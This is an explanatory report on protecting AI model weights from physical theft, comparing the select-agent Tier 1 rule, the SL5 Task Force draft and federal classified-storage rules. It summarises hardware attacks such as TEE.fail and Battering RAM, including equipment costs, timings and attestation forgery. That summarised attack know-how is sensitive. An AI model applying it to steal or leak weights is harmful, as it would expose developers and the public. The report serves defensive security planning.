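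This attack would not work well on a frontier model. At one byte per transmission, a 2 TB model would take more than six years to leak even at 10,000 transmissions a second. The researchers also left the AI chip out of their prototype because the board was too small, and AI data centres do not depend on Wi-Fi. But the same channel could leak a 32-byte encryption key in 32 transmissions, and earlier researchers mostly used hidden channels like this one to leak keys.

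### Why a stolen drive is useless without its key

A company can make stealing drives almost pointless by encrypting them, which is known as encryption at rest. The drive or the storage software scrambles the files with a secret key, which is needed to read them. The key is usually 256 bits long, which gives about 10^77 possible keys, far too many to guess. A burglar who took every drive in the building couldn't read the files, as long as the keys were kept somewhere else.

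The burglar could still keep the drives and open them with a key stolen later. A company that loses an encrypted drive should therefore re-encrypt its remaining copies with a new key and destroy every copy of the old key.

Encryption at rest leaves a thief with two targets, the keys and the unencrypted weights in working chips. Thiergart and colleagues accept that data has to be unencrypted while a chip computes with it.

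Keys are hard to contain because they are small. An egress cap tight enough to hold the weights back for a month would let a key out in a fraction of a second. One person could carry out the encrypted drives while an accomplice sent the key over the network, and the cap would stop neither of them. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want each AI chip to hold its keys in separate storage that the rest of the server can't read. They also want two authorised people to approve operations on protected models and their keys, for example by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone.

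Weights in a running chip are harder to steal than weights on a drive. The chip's memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so a thief who unplugs a server and takes it home does not get the model. A large model is also spread over many chips. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a 2 TB model needs at least 25 of them. To get the weights from the chips, a thief has to work on the machines while they are running.

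### Cheap attacks on protected memory

The main commercial defence for data being processed is the trusted execution environment, a hardware feature that encrypts the data or isolates it from the rest of the computer. It should protect the data even from an administrator who controls the operating system. The processor can also issue an attestation, a signed proof that it is genuine and that the protection is switched on. A developer that runs its model on someone else's servers could use these proofs to decide which machines receive the key that decrypts the weights.

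In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on these protections. Each used a small device placed between the processor and its memory, so the attacker needed access to the inside of the server. The table's costs for two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM, come from Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the third.

| Attack | Memory affected | Protections defeated | Equipment cost | What the attacker gains |
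|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4, an older type | Intel SGX | About $1,000 (Keysight) | Forged proofs that look genuine |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $50 (Keysight) | Reading and changing protected data on Intel; forged proofs on AMD |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, a newer type | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 (Chuang and colleagues) | Secret keys and forged proofs, including a way to pass Nvidia's checks |

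SGX protects part of a program, while TDX and SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a real one. Earlier researchers had estimated that the equipment for this kind of attack cost about $170,000, and some companies that relied on trusted execution environments had argued that the attack was practical only in a laboratory. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts and concluded that a hobbyist could do the same.

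According to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), the TEE.fail attack takes about three minutes, although the attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. The three minutes probably leave out most of the preparation. Even so, if the first alarm sounded when the intruder opened the server, guards who took fifteen minutes would arrive far too late. KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers helped develop the Battering RAM attack, warned that it leaves no trace and named data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as likely routes.

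None of the three teams stole a model's weights. While a model is running, its weights are mostly in memory inside the same package as the AI chip, but the teams' devices connect to the server's main memory. The TEE.fail equipment could also monitor only one of at least sixteen memory channels at a time.

The forged proofs are a greater danger to weights. Chuang and colleagues ran work on an unprotected machine while presenting an Nvidia proof from a different computer. They did not break the encryption in Nvidia's chip, but a developer that releases its key to any machine with a valid proof could send it to one where the thief can read everything.

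According to Nertney, Nvidia wanted the H100 to prevent devices attached to a server's data connections or main memory from leaking anything, but considered "sophisticated" physical attacks out of scope. The H100 encrypts all data that enters or leaves it, but depends on the Intel, AMD or ARM processor to protect the main memory. TEE.fail defeated Intel's and AMD's memory protection, and the attack's low cost makes it hard to call sophisticated.

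### The chipmakers' replies

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirmed that the attack extended earlier work to its newer server processors, but still considered such physical attacks out of scope. AMD thanked the researchers behind Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) but, for the same reason, declined to release a fix. It gave the TEE.fail team a similar answer in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

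The chipmakers sometimes fix attacks that need physical access. BadRAM, a 2024 attack, used $10 equipment according to SecurityWeek, and KU Leuven reports that Intel and AMD dealt with it through software. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes updates that the company released in December 2025 for another physical attack, although it considered the attack out of scope. TEE.fail is harder to fix. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption on existing processors with an update. Intel had accepted weaker encryption in order to cover more memory. Its earlier design for personal computers had stronger encryption but covered only 512 MB, while the server design covers up to 1 TB.

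Intel and AMD have a reasonable argument, because they designed these products for data centres and expected the operator to provide physical security. A trusted execution environment is not a substitute for trusting the operator. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that a machine is in a secure location, or sending secrets only to particular processors known to be in one, and both remedies depend on someone guarding the building.

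Thiergart and colleagues also note that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks and list this among the gaps between current AI chips and what SL5 requires. This gap matters most for weights on rented servers or customers' premises. A developer that runs its model only in its own building, with staff it trusts, relies less on attestation.

### How closing the network raises the value of the door

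An egress cap is effective only if all outbound traffic passes through it. An intruder who added a 100 Mbit/s link that bypassed the cap could send out the compressed weights of a 2 TB model in 2.8 hours. The cap would still be working normally, and its records would show nothing unusual.

A thief who can use either route will choose the easier one. In an invented example, a spy agency has a 40 per cent chance of stealing the weights over the network and a 20 per cent chance of stealing them on site. If the developer cuts the network figure to 10 per cent, the agency goes to the building instead and succeeds 20 per cent of the time. Cutting the network figure again, to 5 per cent, would not lower the agency's chance of success until the developer also improved the building's security. This applies only to thieves who can send people to the site. A hacker who works alone from abroad may give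 up, so the network improvements would still deter many attackers.

A state may use people when no network connection is available. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, where the computers had no internet connection. Someone probably carried the worm in on USB drives. Its makers wanted to damage equipment rather than steal data, and getting terabytes out would be harder than getting a small program in. But the security of an isolated network still depends on who enters the building and what they bring.

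### A burglar, a technician and a covert team

The effect of the Tier 1 rule depends heavily on who is trying to steal the weights. The table applies the rule's main controls to a burglar who breaks in at night, a technician whose badge opens the doors, and a covert team working for a state.

| Tier 1 control | Burglar | Technician with a badge | Covert state team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three barriers | Delay the burglar | No effect, because the badge opens the doors | Some delay, or none if the team has working credentials |
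| Alarm system | Reports the break-in | No alarm, because the entry is authorised | Reports the entry unless the team avoids or disables the sensors |
| Fifteen-minute response | May be in time to recover a drive | Starts only if a colleague reports the technician | Probably too late to stop the team planting a device |
| Background and suitability checks | No effect | May exclude or expose a risky person | May expose a false identity, but could miss a recruited employee |
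| Escort | No effect | Strong, but only if the technician lacks approval | May stop someone who poses as a visitor or repair worker |
| Procedures for visitors' belongings | No effect | Little effect, because they apply to visitors | May find a portable drive, but could miss a small device |

Barriers and alarms work best against burglars, but encryption already makes most of what a burglar could take useless. Barriers and alarms are still worth having because a company may have overlooked an unencrypted backup or laptop, and a burglar could plant a device.

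The escort is the most important safeguard against the technician, but the Tier 1 rule requires escorts only for people without approval. If an AI company copied the rule and approved its own repair staff, they could work alone beside the weights. To prevent this, the company would have to escort technicians even after approving them, or require them to work in pairs.

A technician who opens a running server could plausibly get at the weights or keys inside it, even with an escort present. Just as a laboratory can move a biological agent to another room before a repair, a data centre could unload the weights from a server and erase its keys before anyone opens it. The hardware already supports part of this. According to Nertney, the H100 loses its encryption keys when it resets, and it clears its memory before the next user gets access.

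Unloading the weights wouldn't stop a technician from leaving a device inside the server to read the next model that runs on it. An escort could prevent this only if they knew what the inside of the server should look like. A guard with no technical training might watch the technician install the device and mistake it for an ordinary repair. The company could reduce this risk by photographing the inside of each server before and after the work and having a different technician compare the pictures.

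The covert team is the hardest of the three to stop. It may recruit the technician, or enter under a false identity without setting off an alarm. The team could also trigger false alarms for weeks until the guards stopped taking alarms seriously.

An alarm is still useful even if the guards arrive after the team has left, because a planted device may need days or weeks to collect what its owners want. If the company takes the affected servers out of service, inspects them and replaces their keys in that time, the device may be useless. The outcome depends on how quickly the company inspects its machines after an unexplained alarm, and the Tier 1 rule sets no time limit for that.

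If the team altered the hardware before delivery, it would never need to enter the building, and the Tier 1 controls would do almost nothing to stop it. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want companies to test a sample of AI chips before accepting delivery, and to inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as X-rays and electrical tests.

### Hardware that erases its own keys

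Guards take minutes to arrive, but tamper-resistant hardware can react to an intruder in a fraction of a second. Its sensors detect when someone opens or drills into it, and a circuit then erases the keys. In the Sandia model, this brings the chances of communication and a timely response close to 1. The remaining weakness is detection, because an attacker who evades the sensors triggers no response.

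Banks already use hardware security modules, sealed devices that store keys and can erase them if someone tampers with the case. These modules could protect the encryption key for a company's stored weights today. Weights in use are much harder to protect, because an AI chip produces a lot of heat and needs fast connections to many other chips, so engineers can't simply seal the chip in a similar case.

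False alarms are a problem for this kind of hardware because a fault or a careless repair could erase the keys and take the model out of service. An attacker could also cause this damage deliberately. The company therefore needs a backup key, which becomes another target.

Based on RAND's scores, tamper resistance would probably stop the burglar and most dishonest technicians, but not always a state, which could take a sealed device to its own laboratory and spend months on it. Guards and inventory checks would therefore still be useful, if only to reveal that a device was missing.

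A sealed device to protect weights while they are in use is still a proposal. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked experts from industry, government and civil society to rank projects that could improve AI security. A project to "design and build" a "tamper-proof secure weight module" ranked eighth for importance. Using trusted execution environments to protect weights and other AI components ranked fourth.

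Neither project made the top ten for cost-effectiveness, which compares importance with the effort required and how much others are already doing. The weight module probably missed the list because it would be difficult to build. Government background checks for staff with access to sensitive AI systems came tenth, so the experts may have expected vetting the technician to bring results sooner than sealing the chip. The ranking came from a small group, with 14 people at the main workshop. Some of the researchers have a financial interest in companies that sell AI security services, but the overlaps they disclosed do not include the weight module.

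Thiergart and colleagues would require AI chips that handle protected models to have tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, including in the parts that do the computing. Current chips fall short of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, still rely on the main processor's trusted execution environment to isolate their memory, which is the kind of protection TEE.fail defeated. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, removes this dependence by letting the AI chip control its own memory.

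Chipmakers need years to add such features, so a developer that wants them has to ask while the chip is being designed. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and its draft lists the availability of suitable chips by then as an open question.

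## What physical security rules have been written for weights?

Chips that could protect weights from someone with physical access to the hardware are still years away, so for now security depends more on the room. No government seems to have written a binding rule for rooms that hold weights that is as specific as the Tier 1 rule. The most detailed proposal is the SL5 Task Force's draft standard, version 0.1, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026. It takes most of its building rules from Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705, the standard that American intelligence agencies use for their secure rooms.

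ICD 705 replaced Director of Central Intelligence Directive 6/9, which APHIS consulted for its guidance on select agents. The pathogen guidance and the SL5 draft therefore both trace back to Directive 6/9. Both include a fifteen-minute response time, but their agreement is weak evidence that fifteen minutes is the right figure, since neither group derived it independently.

### Open and closed storage

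ICD 705 covers sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), where staff handle the most closely held intelligence. In a closed-storage SCIF, staff lock the material in government-approved containers whenever the room is empty. In an open-storage SCIF, they may leave it out. According to Thiergart and colleagues, responders must arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm for closed storage and within 5 minutes for open storage. Locked containers delay an intruder, which gives guards more time to respond.

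The federal rule for storing other classified information, 32 CFR 2001.43, applies the same idea with more options. In the table, "layered security" means additional controls around the room, such as a guarded building or a fence.

| Where the material is | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Government-approved safe | One of three: an inspection every 2 hours, an alarm with responders within 15 minutes, or layered security with a high-grade lock | Nothing further |
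| Open storage with layered security | Alarm with responders within 15 minutes | Inspection every 4 hours, or an alarm with responders within 30 minutes |
| Open storage without layered security | Alarm with responders within 5 minutes | Same as Top Secret |

Under this rule, a faster response makes up for weaker barriers. Option A of the Tier 1 rule has no such link.

If someone gets in, an agency can treat the contents as compromised and change a code or cancel an operation, but a developer has no such remedy for weights that a thief has already copied.

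### The SL5 draft's red zones

The SL5 draft requires every machine with a network path to protected weights to be in a red zone, a hardened area built to ICD 705. This applies to the offices from which researchers connect, so a room in San Francisco would need the same construction as the data centre. The Tier 1 rule covers only the rooms where someone could reach the agent.

The walls, floor and ceiling of a red zone must form a continuous enclosure. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them, in which case they must not open and must block light and radio signals. Pipes and ducts for power, cooling and fire suppression must not leave a gap. Every entrance and exit has a small lobby with two interlocked doors, multi-factor authentication, and sensors that detect a second person slipping in. These stop an intruder from following an employee through, which is possible with the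 single card-controlled door common in Tier 1 laboratories.

The alarm system must cover every entry point on the perimeter and detect movement inside, which is more than the Tier 1 rule requires.

The draft also addresses signal leakage, a risk that pathogens don't pose. Red zones need radio shielding and filtered power, and the equipment inside must have its wireless functions removed or disabled. Racks that process protected weights need their own shielding, rated at 100 decibels, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. Cables carrying traffic from a weight enclave out of the red zone must run through hardened, alarmed conduit even if the traffic is encrypted. Ordinary SCIFs need that conduit only for unencrypted traffic.

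Thiergart and colleagues propose applying only the parts of ICD 705 that fit the threat. A company concerned mainly with theft of weights and keys would need fewer of the requirements than one that also fears sabotage or theft of research ideas. They don't list which requirements address which threat. Soundproof walls seem an obvious candidate to drop when protecting only weights, since a model's weights are too large to leak through conversation.

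They also don't specify whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building. That choice determines how much delay the barriers can add. If the enclave is a locked rack in a shared hall, everyone who works in the hall is already past most of the doors.

The draft requires "security in depth", meaning layers of protection outside the red zone such as fences and controlled areas. It sets no minimum number of layers, whereas Tier 1 requires three barriers. A site with a secured building entrance, an interlocked lobby and locked racks would probably still meet the Tier 1 minimum.

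### Escorts and pairs

Far fewer people may enter a red zone alone than may enter a Tier 1 laboratory. The SL5 Task Force grades staff by sensitivity level, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. Only SenL-5 holders may enter a red zone without an escort. Everyone else, including vendors and SenL-4 staff, must have a SenL-5 holder with them at all times, and the company must log what they do.

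Two authorised people must also be present "at all times", whereas the Tier 1 rule would let an approved technician work alone beside the servers. The wording could mean that the red zone is never empty, or only that nobody is ever in it alone. Either way, a repair visit by an outside technician appears to require two SenL-5 holders, since the technician doesn't count as authorised.

The pair may matter more than the guards, because the two people could see someone opening a server and call for help or cut the power before any outside responder left the guardroom. But the arrangement fails if a spy agency recruits both of them.

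SenL-5 replaces a government clearance. Thiergart argued in her 2025 talk that the clearance process is too slow for AI companies, and that many of their technical staff are foreign nationals whom they couldn't replace. Under the draft, staff complete a private version of the government's background questionnaire, form SF-86, and the company interviews SenL-4 and SenL-5 candidates and their referees. It rescreens SenL-5 holders every 13 months, whereas federal approval for access to select agents lasts up to three years. However, the Attorney General can check records that a company can't, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that private vetting has inherent limits. They leave open whether private vetting is good enough for SL5 without government help.

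### Which kind of storage a running model resembles

The SL5 draft gives response times for both open and closed storage but doesn't specify which applies to running models. Open storage is the better match because the weights are unencrypted in the chips while the model computes, and a company can't lock them in a safe at night if the model has to train or answer requests around the clock. An intruder in the room has reached the weights, just as an intruder in an open-storage SCIF has reached the papers on the desk.

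A locked rack or a trusted execution environment may not be an adequate substitute for the safe. The government tests its approved safes for how long they resist forced and covert opening, and nobody seems to have given a running AI server a comparable rating. The draft's rating for racks measures how well they block radio signals. Researchers defeated several trusted execution environments with equipment costing less than $1,000.

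Encrypted drives whose keys are kept in another building are closer to closed storage, so one site could reasonably have a 5-minute response limit for the hall where models run and a 15-minute limit for the room with the backups.

A thief copying to a portable drive at 1 GB per second would have 300 GB after five minutes and 900 GB after fifteen, and neither is a complete 2 TB model. But both limits would be too slow to stop someone from copying weights that were already compressed, or from finishing the three-minute attack on memory encryption. The shorter limit therefore helps most against a thief who has prepared little beforehand and has to do a lot of work on site.

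The federal storage rule allows a fifteen-minute response, instead of five, for Top Secret material in open storage if the site has layered security. The SL5 draft requires layered security everywhere but doesn't mention this allowance. If a later version adopted it, the response time for a running model would be fifteen minutes, the same as for anthrax.

Here is how the three sets of rules compare.

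| | Tier 1 rule | SL5 draft | Federal rule for Top Secret storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | At least three, each adding delay | Continuous enclosure with interlocked doors, plus an unspecified number of outer layers | An approved safe, a vault or a specially built room |
| Alarm | In registered space or the areas that give access to it, unless people are present | At all perimeter entry points, with motion detection inside | Required for open storage; one of three options for safes |
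| Escort | Continuous, for people without approval who could reach an agent | Continuous, by a SenL-5 holder, for everyone below SenL-5; two authorised people present at all times | None in the storage rule, but only cleared people who need the information may have access |
| Response time | 15 minutes to the first barrier, or barriers that hold until responders arrive | 5 minutes for open storage, 15 for closed | 5 or 15 minutes for open storage; 15 for safes that rely on an alarm |
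| Who checks compliance | CDC or APHIS inspectors, who can arrive without notice | The company's chief security officer or site security manager | The responsible agency, overseen by the Information Security Oversight Office |

On paper the SL5 draft is stricter than the Tier 1 rule in most rows, and much weaker in the last.

### A company that certifies itself

Before an intelligence agency can use a SCIF, a government official has to accredit it. The SL5 draft gives this job to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private self-certification "provides meaningful security assurance" compared with government accreditation.

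There are practical reasons to let a company's own security officer certify the site. The government accredits rooms for its own secrets, but a commercial model is not classified, so a developer has no obvious official to ask. The officer also knows the site better than a visiting inspector would. But the officer works for the people who would lose money if a data hall failed. If the officer found that the guards take nine minutes to respond instead of five, refusing certification could idle thousands of expensive chips, and nobody outside the company would know if the officer signed anyway.

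Tier 1 laboratories certify much themselves, including their response times, but an inspector may later ask to see the evidence, and the government can suspend a laboratory's registration. RAND has studied how regulators in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care enforce security standards, as a guide to what might work for AI. A middle course for SL5 would be to have an independent auditor time the guards and publish only a pass or fail. That would give outsiders more reason to believe the certificate without revealing the site's weak points.

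The draft has changed little since March. A web edition from Thiergart and colleagues, marked as updated on 4 June 2026, is still version 0.1. Its chapter on buildings, the SL5 Task Force's *ICD 705 Facility Requirements*, has the same response times and still has the company certify itself. According to MATS, a research training programme, the team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers. That work may lead to the next changes.

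### Physical measures below SL5

RAND's work on the lower security levels includes much less about buildings. In its 2024 report, RAND recommended that companies keep all copies of their weights on a small number of monitored systems and give fewer people access to the weights. Although neither step is a physical barrier, both make barriers cheaper because the company has fewer rooms to guard.

RAND has also published a list of controls, two of which apply directly to buildings. Companies should let only authorised staff into areas with sensitive data, and control entry with badges, guards and surveillance. These correspond roughly to the Tier 1 rule's access controls, but they don't set a number of barriers or a deadline for guards to respond.

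RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, is a standard with 262 controls against 31 kinds of attack that criminals or insiders could feasibly carry out. Companies should be able to adopt the controls within six to twelve months. RAND adapted them from the same National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue that the SL5 draft uses. The catalogue's physical controls cover locks, guards, visitor records and alarms, but leave most details, including required response times, to each organisation.

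That may be reasonable for SL3, since RAND's 2024 scores suggest that only states are likely to manage the most elaborate physical attacks. Criminals are mostly left with simpler methods. RAND describes attackers who posed as overnight janitors to plant keyloggers in a London bank, and warns about discarded drives that nobody wiped and laptops in employees' homes. Escorting cleaners and shredding old drives would help with the first two, but a guard at the data centre would not protect a laptop in someone's home.

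The case for guards begins at higher security levels. RAND's examples include a data facility in Chicago where thieves overpowered the guard and took thousands of dollars' worth of servers, the fourth break-in there in two years. This was an ordinary crime, and it shows that one guard can be a weak barrier. In another example, hackers got into hundreds of thousands of Verkada security cameras, which burglars could have used to find blind spots. The SL5 draft's interlocked doors and the Tier 1 alarm would do little for a company whose door and camera systems were open to intruders. The select agent regulation's information-security clause addresses this problem.

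RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centres at SL5, the highest security level, that only run finished models. They would have fixed software and limited connections, with some links carrying data in only one direction. RAND says companies could build them with proven technology, but that constraints such as restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

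### Official standards for AI data centres

Recent technical standards for AI data centres concentrate on the computers. The European standards body ETSI published one in 2026. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) lists its groups of requirements as access management, data protection, integrity, auditing, incident response and resilience, none of which is about the building. In the United States, NIST released a draft of Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* in July 2026. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* (2026) says the draft is voluntary and deals with the computing environment, but adds that earlier NIST publications became conditions of federal contracts.

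A contract is probably the quickest way to make a physical rule binding on a developer, and the officials who would write one have at least heard the proposals. NIST (2026) scheduled talks on the SL5 draft, RAND's SL3 standard and a government framework for AI data centre security in one session of a July 2026 workshop.

The older standards for data centres leave gaps too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that physical attacks, and attacks on building systems such as power and cooling, matter more when the adversary is a state. The Federal Data Center Enhancement Act, one of the few American laws to address intrusion into data centres, covers only the government's own. Emmanouilidou's *The US is set to delete a datacentre security rule. Bad timing* warned that the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 with no replacement ready.

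### What developers promise

Most developers have published some kind of safety framework. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and says that most risk management in the industry is still voluntary.

The AI companies' frameworks are vague about physical security. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, its scaling policy listed physical security among the measures it expected to use to protect weights, along with encryption and access management, but did not specify what it would consist of. Google DeepMind's framework instead refers to RAND's security levels and recommends higher ones as a model's capabilities grow. How much physical protection this implies depends on how the company interprets the level.

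OpenAI's May 2024 post on secure infrastructure for AI listed round-the-clock monitoring, a ban on carrying data-storage devices in or out, and a two-person rule among the conventional controls for data centres. It also suggested remote "kill switches" that could isolate a data centre or wipe its data after a suspected break-in. These would respond much faster than police could. The post proposed these measures for the industry but did not commit OpenAI to using them at its own sites.

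Developers have a fair reason to say little about their security, since a detailed description would help a thief. But the standard itself can be public, as it is in the select agent programme, where the fifteen-minute rule is published and each laboratory keeps its floor plan and guard rota private. A developer could likewise publish its response time and who last tested it.

### Three laws that mention security

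California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework that includes the cybersecurity practices they use to keep unreleased weights from being altered or transferred without permission. The law doesn't mention barriers, restricted entry or response times. Its provision on reporting unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, applies only if the incident results in death or injury, whereas a Tier 1 laboratory must report every theft and loss.

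The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 required large developers to describe reasonable "administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorised access to their models. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither version specifies a number of barriers or a response time.

European law goes furthest. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the models and their "physical infrastructure". One objective of the code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, is to prevent unauthorised physical access to the systems that hold unreleased weights. The code suggests admitting only staff who need to be in data centres and other sensitive workplaces, and regularly inspecting these places for unauthorised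 people or devices.

Of the three, only the European code clearly mentions restricted entry, and it sets no minimum number of barriers and no response time. Signatories may also use other measures that achieve the same objective. The inspections are still a useful addition to the Tier 1 rule, which does not require searches for hidden equipment.

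## Could an AI data centre meet the Tier 1 rule as written?

No AI data centre could meet the Tier 1 rule as written. Clause (i) and the last barrier depend on approval from the Secretary of Health and Human Services or the head of APHIS, and neither official has a procedure for approving people to work near a computer file. If another agency ran equivalent checks, most large data centres could meet the building requirements with little change. The personnel requirements would be harder to meet because so many workers need to reach the machines.

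The example in this section is an invented site with the kinds of protections that large operators describe. A cloud operator owns a fenced campus and rents one building to an AI developer. The developer's 2 TB model runs there day and night, on servers that the operator's technicians maintain. The building is 1.5 km from the gate, and other customers use the rest of the campus.

### Three barriers are easy to reach

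Darrow (2015), in *Think your data center is more secure than the cloud?*, reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, already had three barriers around its servers. The outermost was a fence that could stop a vehicle. Behind it, a wall enclosed the cooling and electrical equipment, and engineers needed a badge and a PIN to get through. The data halls, which hold the servers, required a badge and PIN again and had metal detectors at the doors.

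Other operators describe similar layers. Microsoft has tall steel and concrete fences, a guarded entrance, and biometric checks inside the building. Google adds a barrier "in certain scenarios" by locking its racks, the cabinets that hold the servers, inside enclosures that can trigger an alarm. With locked racks, the invented site has four barriers. The numbers of people in the table are assumptions.

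| Barrier | Who can pass it | People |
|---|---|---|
| Fence | Everyone who works on the campus or delivers to it | 3,000 |
| Building door | Staff and contractors assigned to the building | 900 |
| Hall door | Technicians, cleaners, and cooling and electrical engineers | 300 |
| Rack lock | Technicians who repair the developer's servers | 40 |

The hall door is the site's third barrier, so the site would comply even with open racks. A city site with no fence would also comply if it had a building door, a hall door and locked racks. So would an ordinary office with a locked lobby, a card-controlled floor and a locked server cupboard. An inspector can tell very little about how well a site protects weights just from knowing that it has three barriers.

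The count also doesn't measure the quality of the barriers. Three doors that open with the same badge count as three barriers, and biometric locks don't raise the count, although they would stop a thief who had only a stolen badge.

Several other clauses would be easy to meet. AWS's *Data Center Controls* describes back-up power, identity checks and escorts for visitors, and security centres that receive alarms at any hour. These measures would largely meet clauses (iii), (vi) and (vii). Clause (ii), which restricts entry outside normal business hours, has no obvious meaning at a site that never closes, but the developer could define business hours and approve the night staff by name.

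### Who would need approval

Only approved people may pass the last barrier, so the developer would want it as close to the machines as possible. At the invented site, 300 people would need approval if the last barrier were the hall door, but only 40 if it were the rack lock.

The Federal Select Agent Program usually treats the freezer as the last barrier until work begins, and the suite door after that. A running model is always in use, so a strict inspector could treat the hall door as the last barrier and require 300 approvals. But a locked rack keeps people in the hall from reaching the machines, while anyone in a laboratory can reach an open vial on a bench, so it would be reasonable to accept the rack lock where there is one. According to Google, conventional data centres have open racks, with nothing between the machines and anyone on the floor.

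Neither door stops a remote administrator, so engineers who could copy the weights from their desks would need approval too. If there were 100 of them, the invented site would need 140 approvals with locked racks, and most of those people might never visit the building.

Some operators try to remove this kind of access. AWS claims in its account of operator access that its staff have no technical means of reaching customers' data in several core services, including the one that rents out virtual computers. If so, its administrators are like laboratory workers who share a room with a locked freezer but have no key, and they would not need approval. The claim doesn't cover the developer's engineers, who need some access to run the model.

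Supervising remote workers is difficult. Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's computer systems, and ProPublica found that it relied on "digital escorts", American staff with security clearances, to supervise them. An engineer would describe a job, and the escort would paste the engineer's commands into the government's system. Many escorts lacked the expertise to notice a harmful command. ProPublica later reported that the Defense Department now requires such escorts to be technically qualified in the systems they supervise. The Tier 1 escort clause requires only that the escort be an approved person, so a data centre could comply with escorts who did not understand what the technician was doing.

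Approved people would also have to supervise the disposal of old drives. In a Tier 1 laboratory, someone who has passed the suitability assessment must stay with infected material until the steriliser reaches its working conditions. At a data centre, the equivalent would be for an approved person to stay with a drive until the crusher destroyed it. Operators already destroy drives on site, so they would only need to add the witness.

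### An alarm and a response for a hall that is never empty

Because clause (v) exempts occupied rooms, a data hall with technicians in it at all hours could comply without an alarm. The exemption makes some sense in a small laboratory, where everyone would notice a stranger. But in a data hall with four technicians working among 300 racks, an intruder could spend a long time in the next aisle unnoticed.

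Large operators go further than the clause requires. AWS requires people to authenticate when they enter a server room and to badge again when they leave, and its doors set off an alarm if forced or held open. Microsoft has cameras on the front and back of every rack. When a door alarm sounds, the security system shows the control room live video of the door, so staff can tell an intrusion from a propped door and direct the guards. In the Sandia model, this raises the probability of communication.

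The response time is a bigger weakness. The Tier 1 rule measures it to the first barrier, which at the invented site is the fence. A guard stationed at the gate is already there when the alarm sounds, so the official response time is zero and the site complies. But if the drive to the building takes 3 minutes and getting through the building to the right rack takes another 4, the guard would reach the intruder after 7 minutes.

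The site would still comply if it relied on police who reached the gate in 14 minutes, but they would take 21 minutes in total to reach the rack. An intruder copying at 1 GB per second would have 420 GB of the 2 TB model when the guard arrived, or 1.26 TB when the police did. An intruder copying weights compressed sixteenfold would finish before either arrived. A developer adapting the rule should therefore measure response time to the rack.

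Automatic defences can act sooner. According to Google, if a locked rack's door alarm goes off and a machine inside signals that someone has opened its case, the affected software can shut down and wipe its sensitive data, and the network can cut off the rack. AWS's *Data Layer* states that a server is automatically disabled in a breach. Google claims that an attacker who reached a machine could not extract any data, but this depends on the sensors detecting the attack.

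A false alarm could also be expensive in an AI data centre, because thousands of chips may be working on one training run. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an incident. A developer might therefore be tempted to make the automatic response less sensitive or require a person to approve it.

### The escort load

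Suppose 200 workers without approval visit the building each day for two hours each. If every visit needs its own escort, the site needs 400 escort-hours a day, or 50 escorts working eight-hour shifts. If escorts work five days in seven and miss 15 per cent of their shifts through leave, illness and training, the site would have to employ about 83 to have 50 on duty each day.

The number falls quickly as the protected area shrinks. In the table, 120 of the 200 visitors enter the halls, and 50 of those open a rack. The last row also assumes that for half of the rack repairs, the developer can unload the weights first, so those visits need no escort.

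| Where visitors need an escort | Visits a day | Escort-hours | Escorts working each day | Escorts employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the building | 200 | 400 | 50 | 83 |
| In the halls | 120 | 240 | 30 | 50 |
| At open racks | 50 | 100 | 13 | 21 |
| At open racks that still hold weights | 25 | 50 | 7 | 11 |

Locking the racks is therefore useful even at a site that already has three barriers. It adds nothing to compliance with clause (iv) there, but it cuts the number of escorts by more than half compared with escorting everyone in the halls. It can't help much with repairs, because someone has to open a broken server, and the SL5 draft's requirement for two approved people would add to the work.

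These are averages. With 50 escorts spread evenly over three shifts, about 17 are on duty at once. If half the visits fell within four hours of the morning, the site would need 50 on duty during those hours. It could stagger the visits or let repairs wait, which would leave expensive chips idle.

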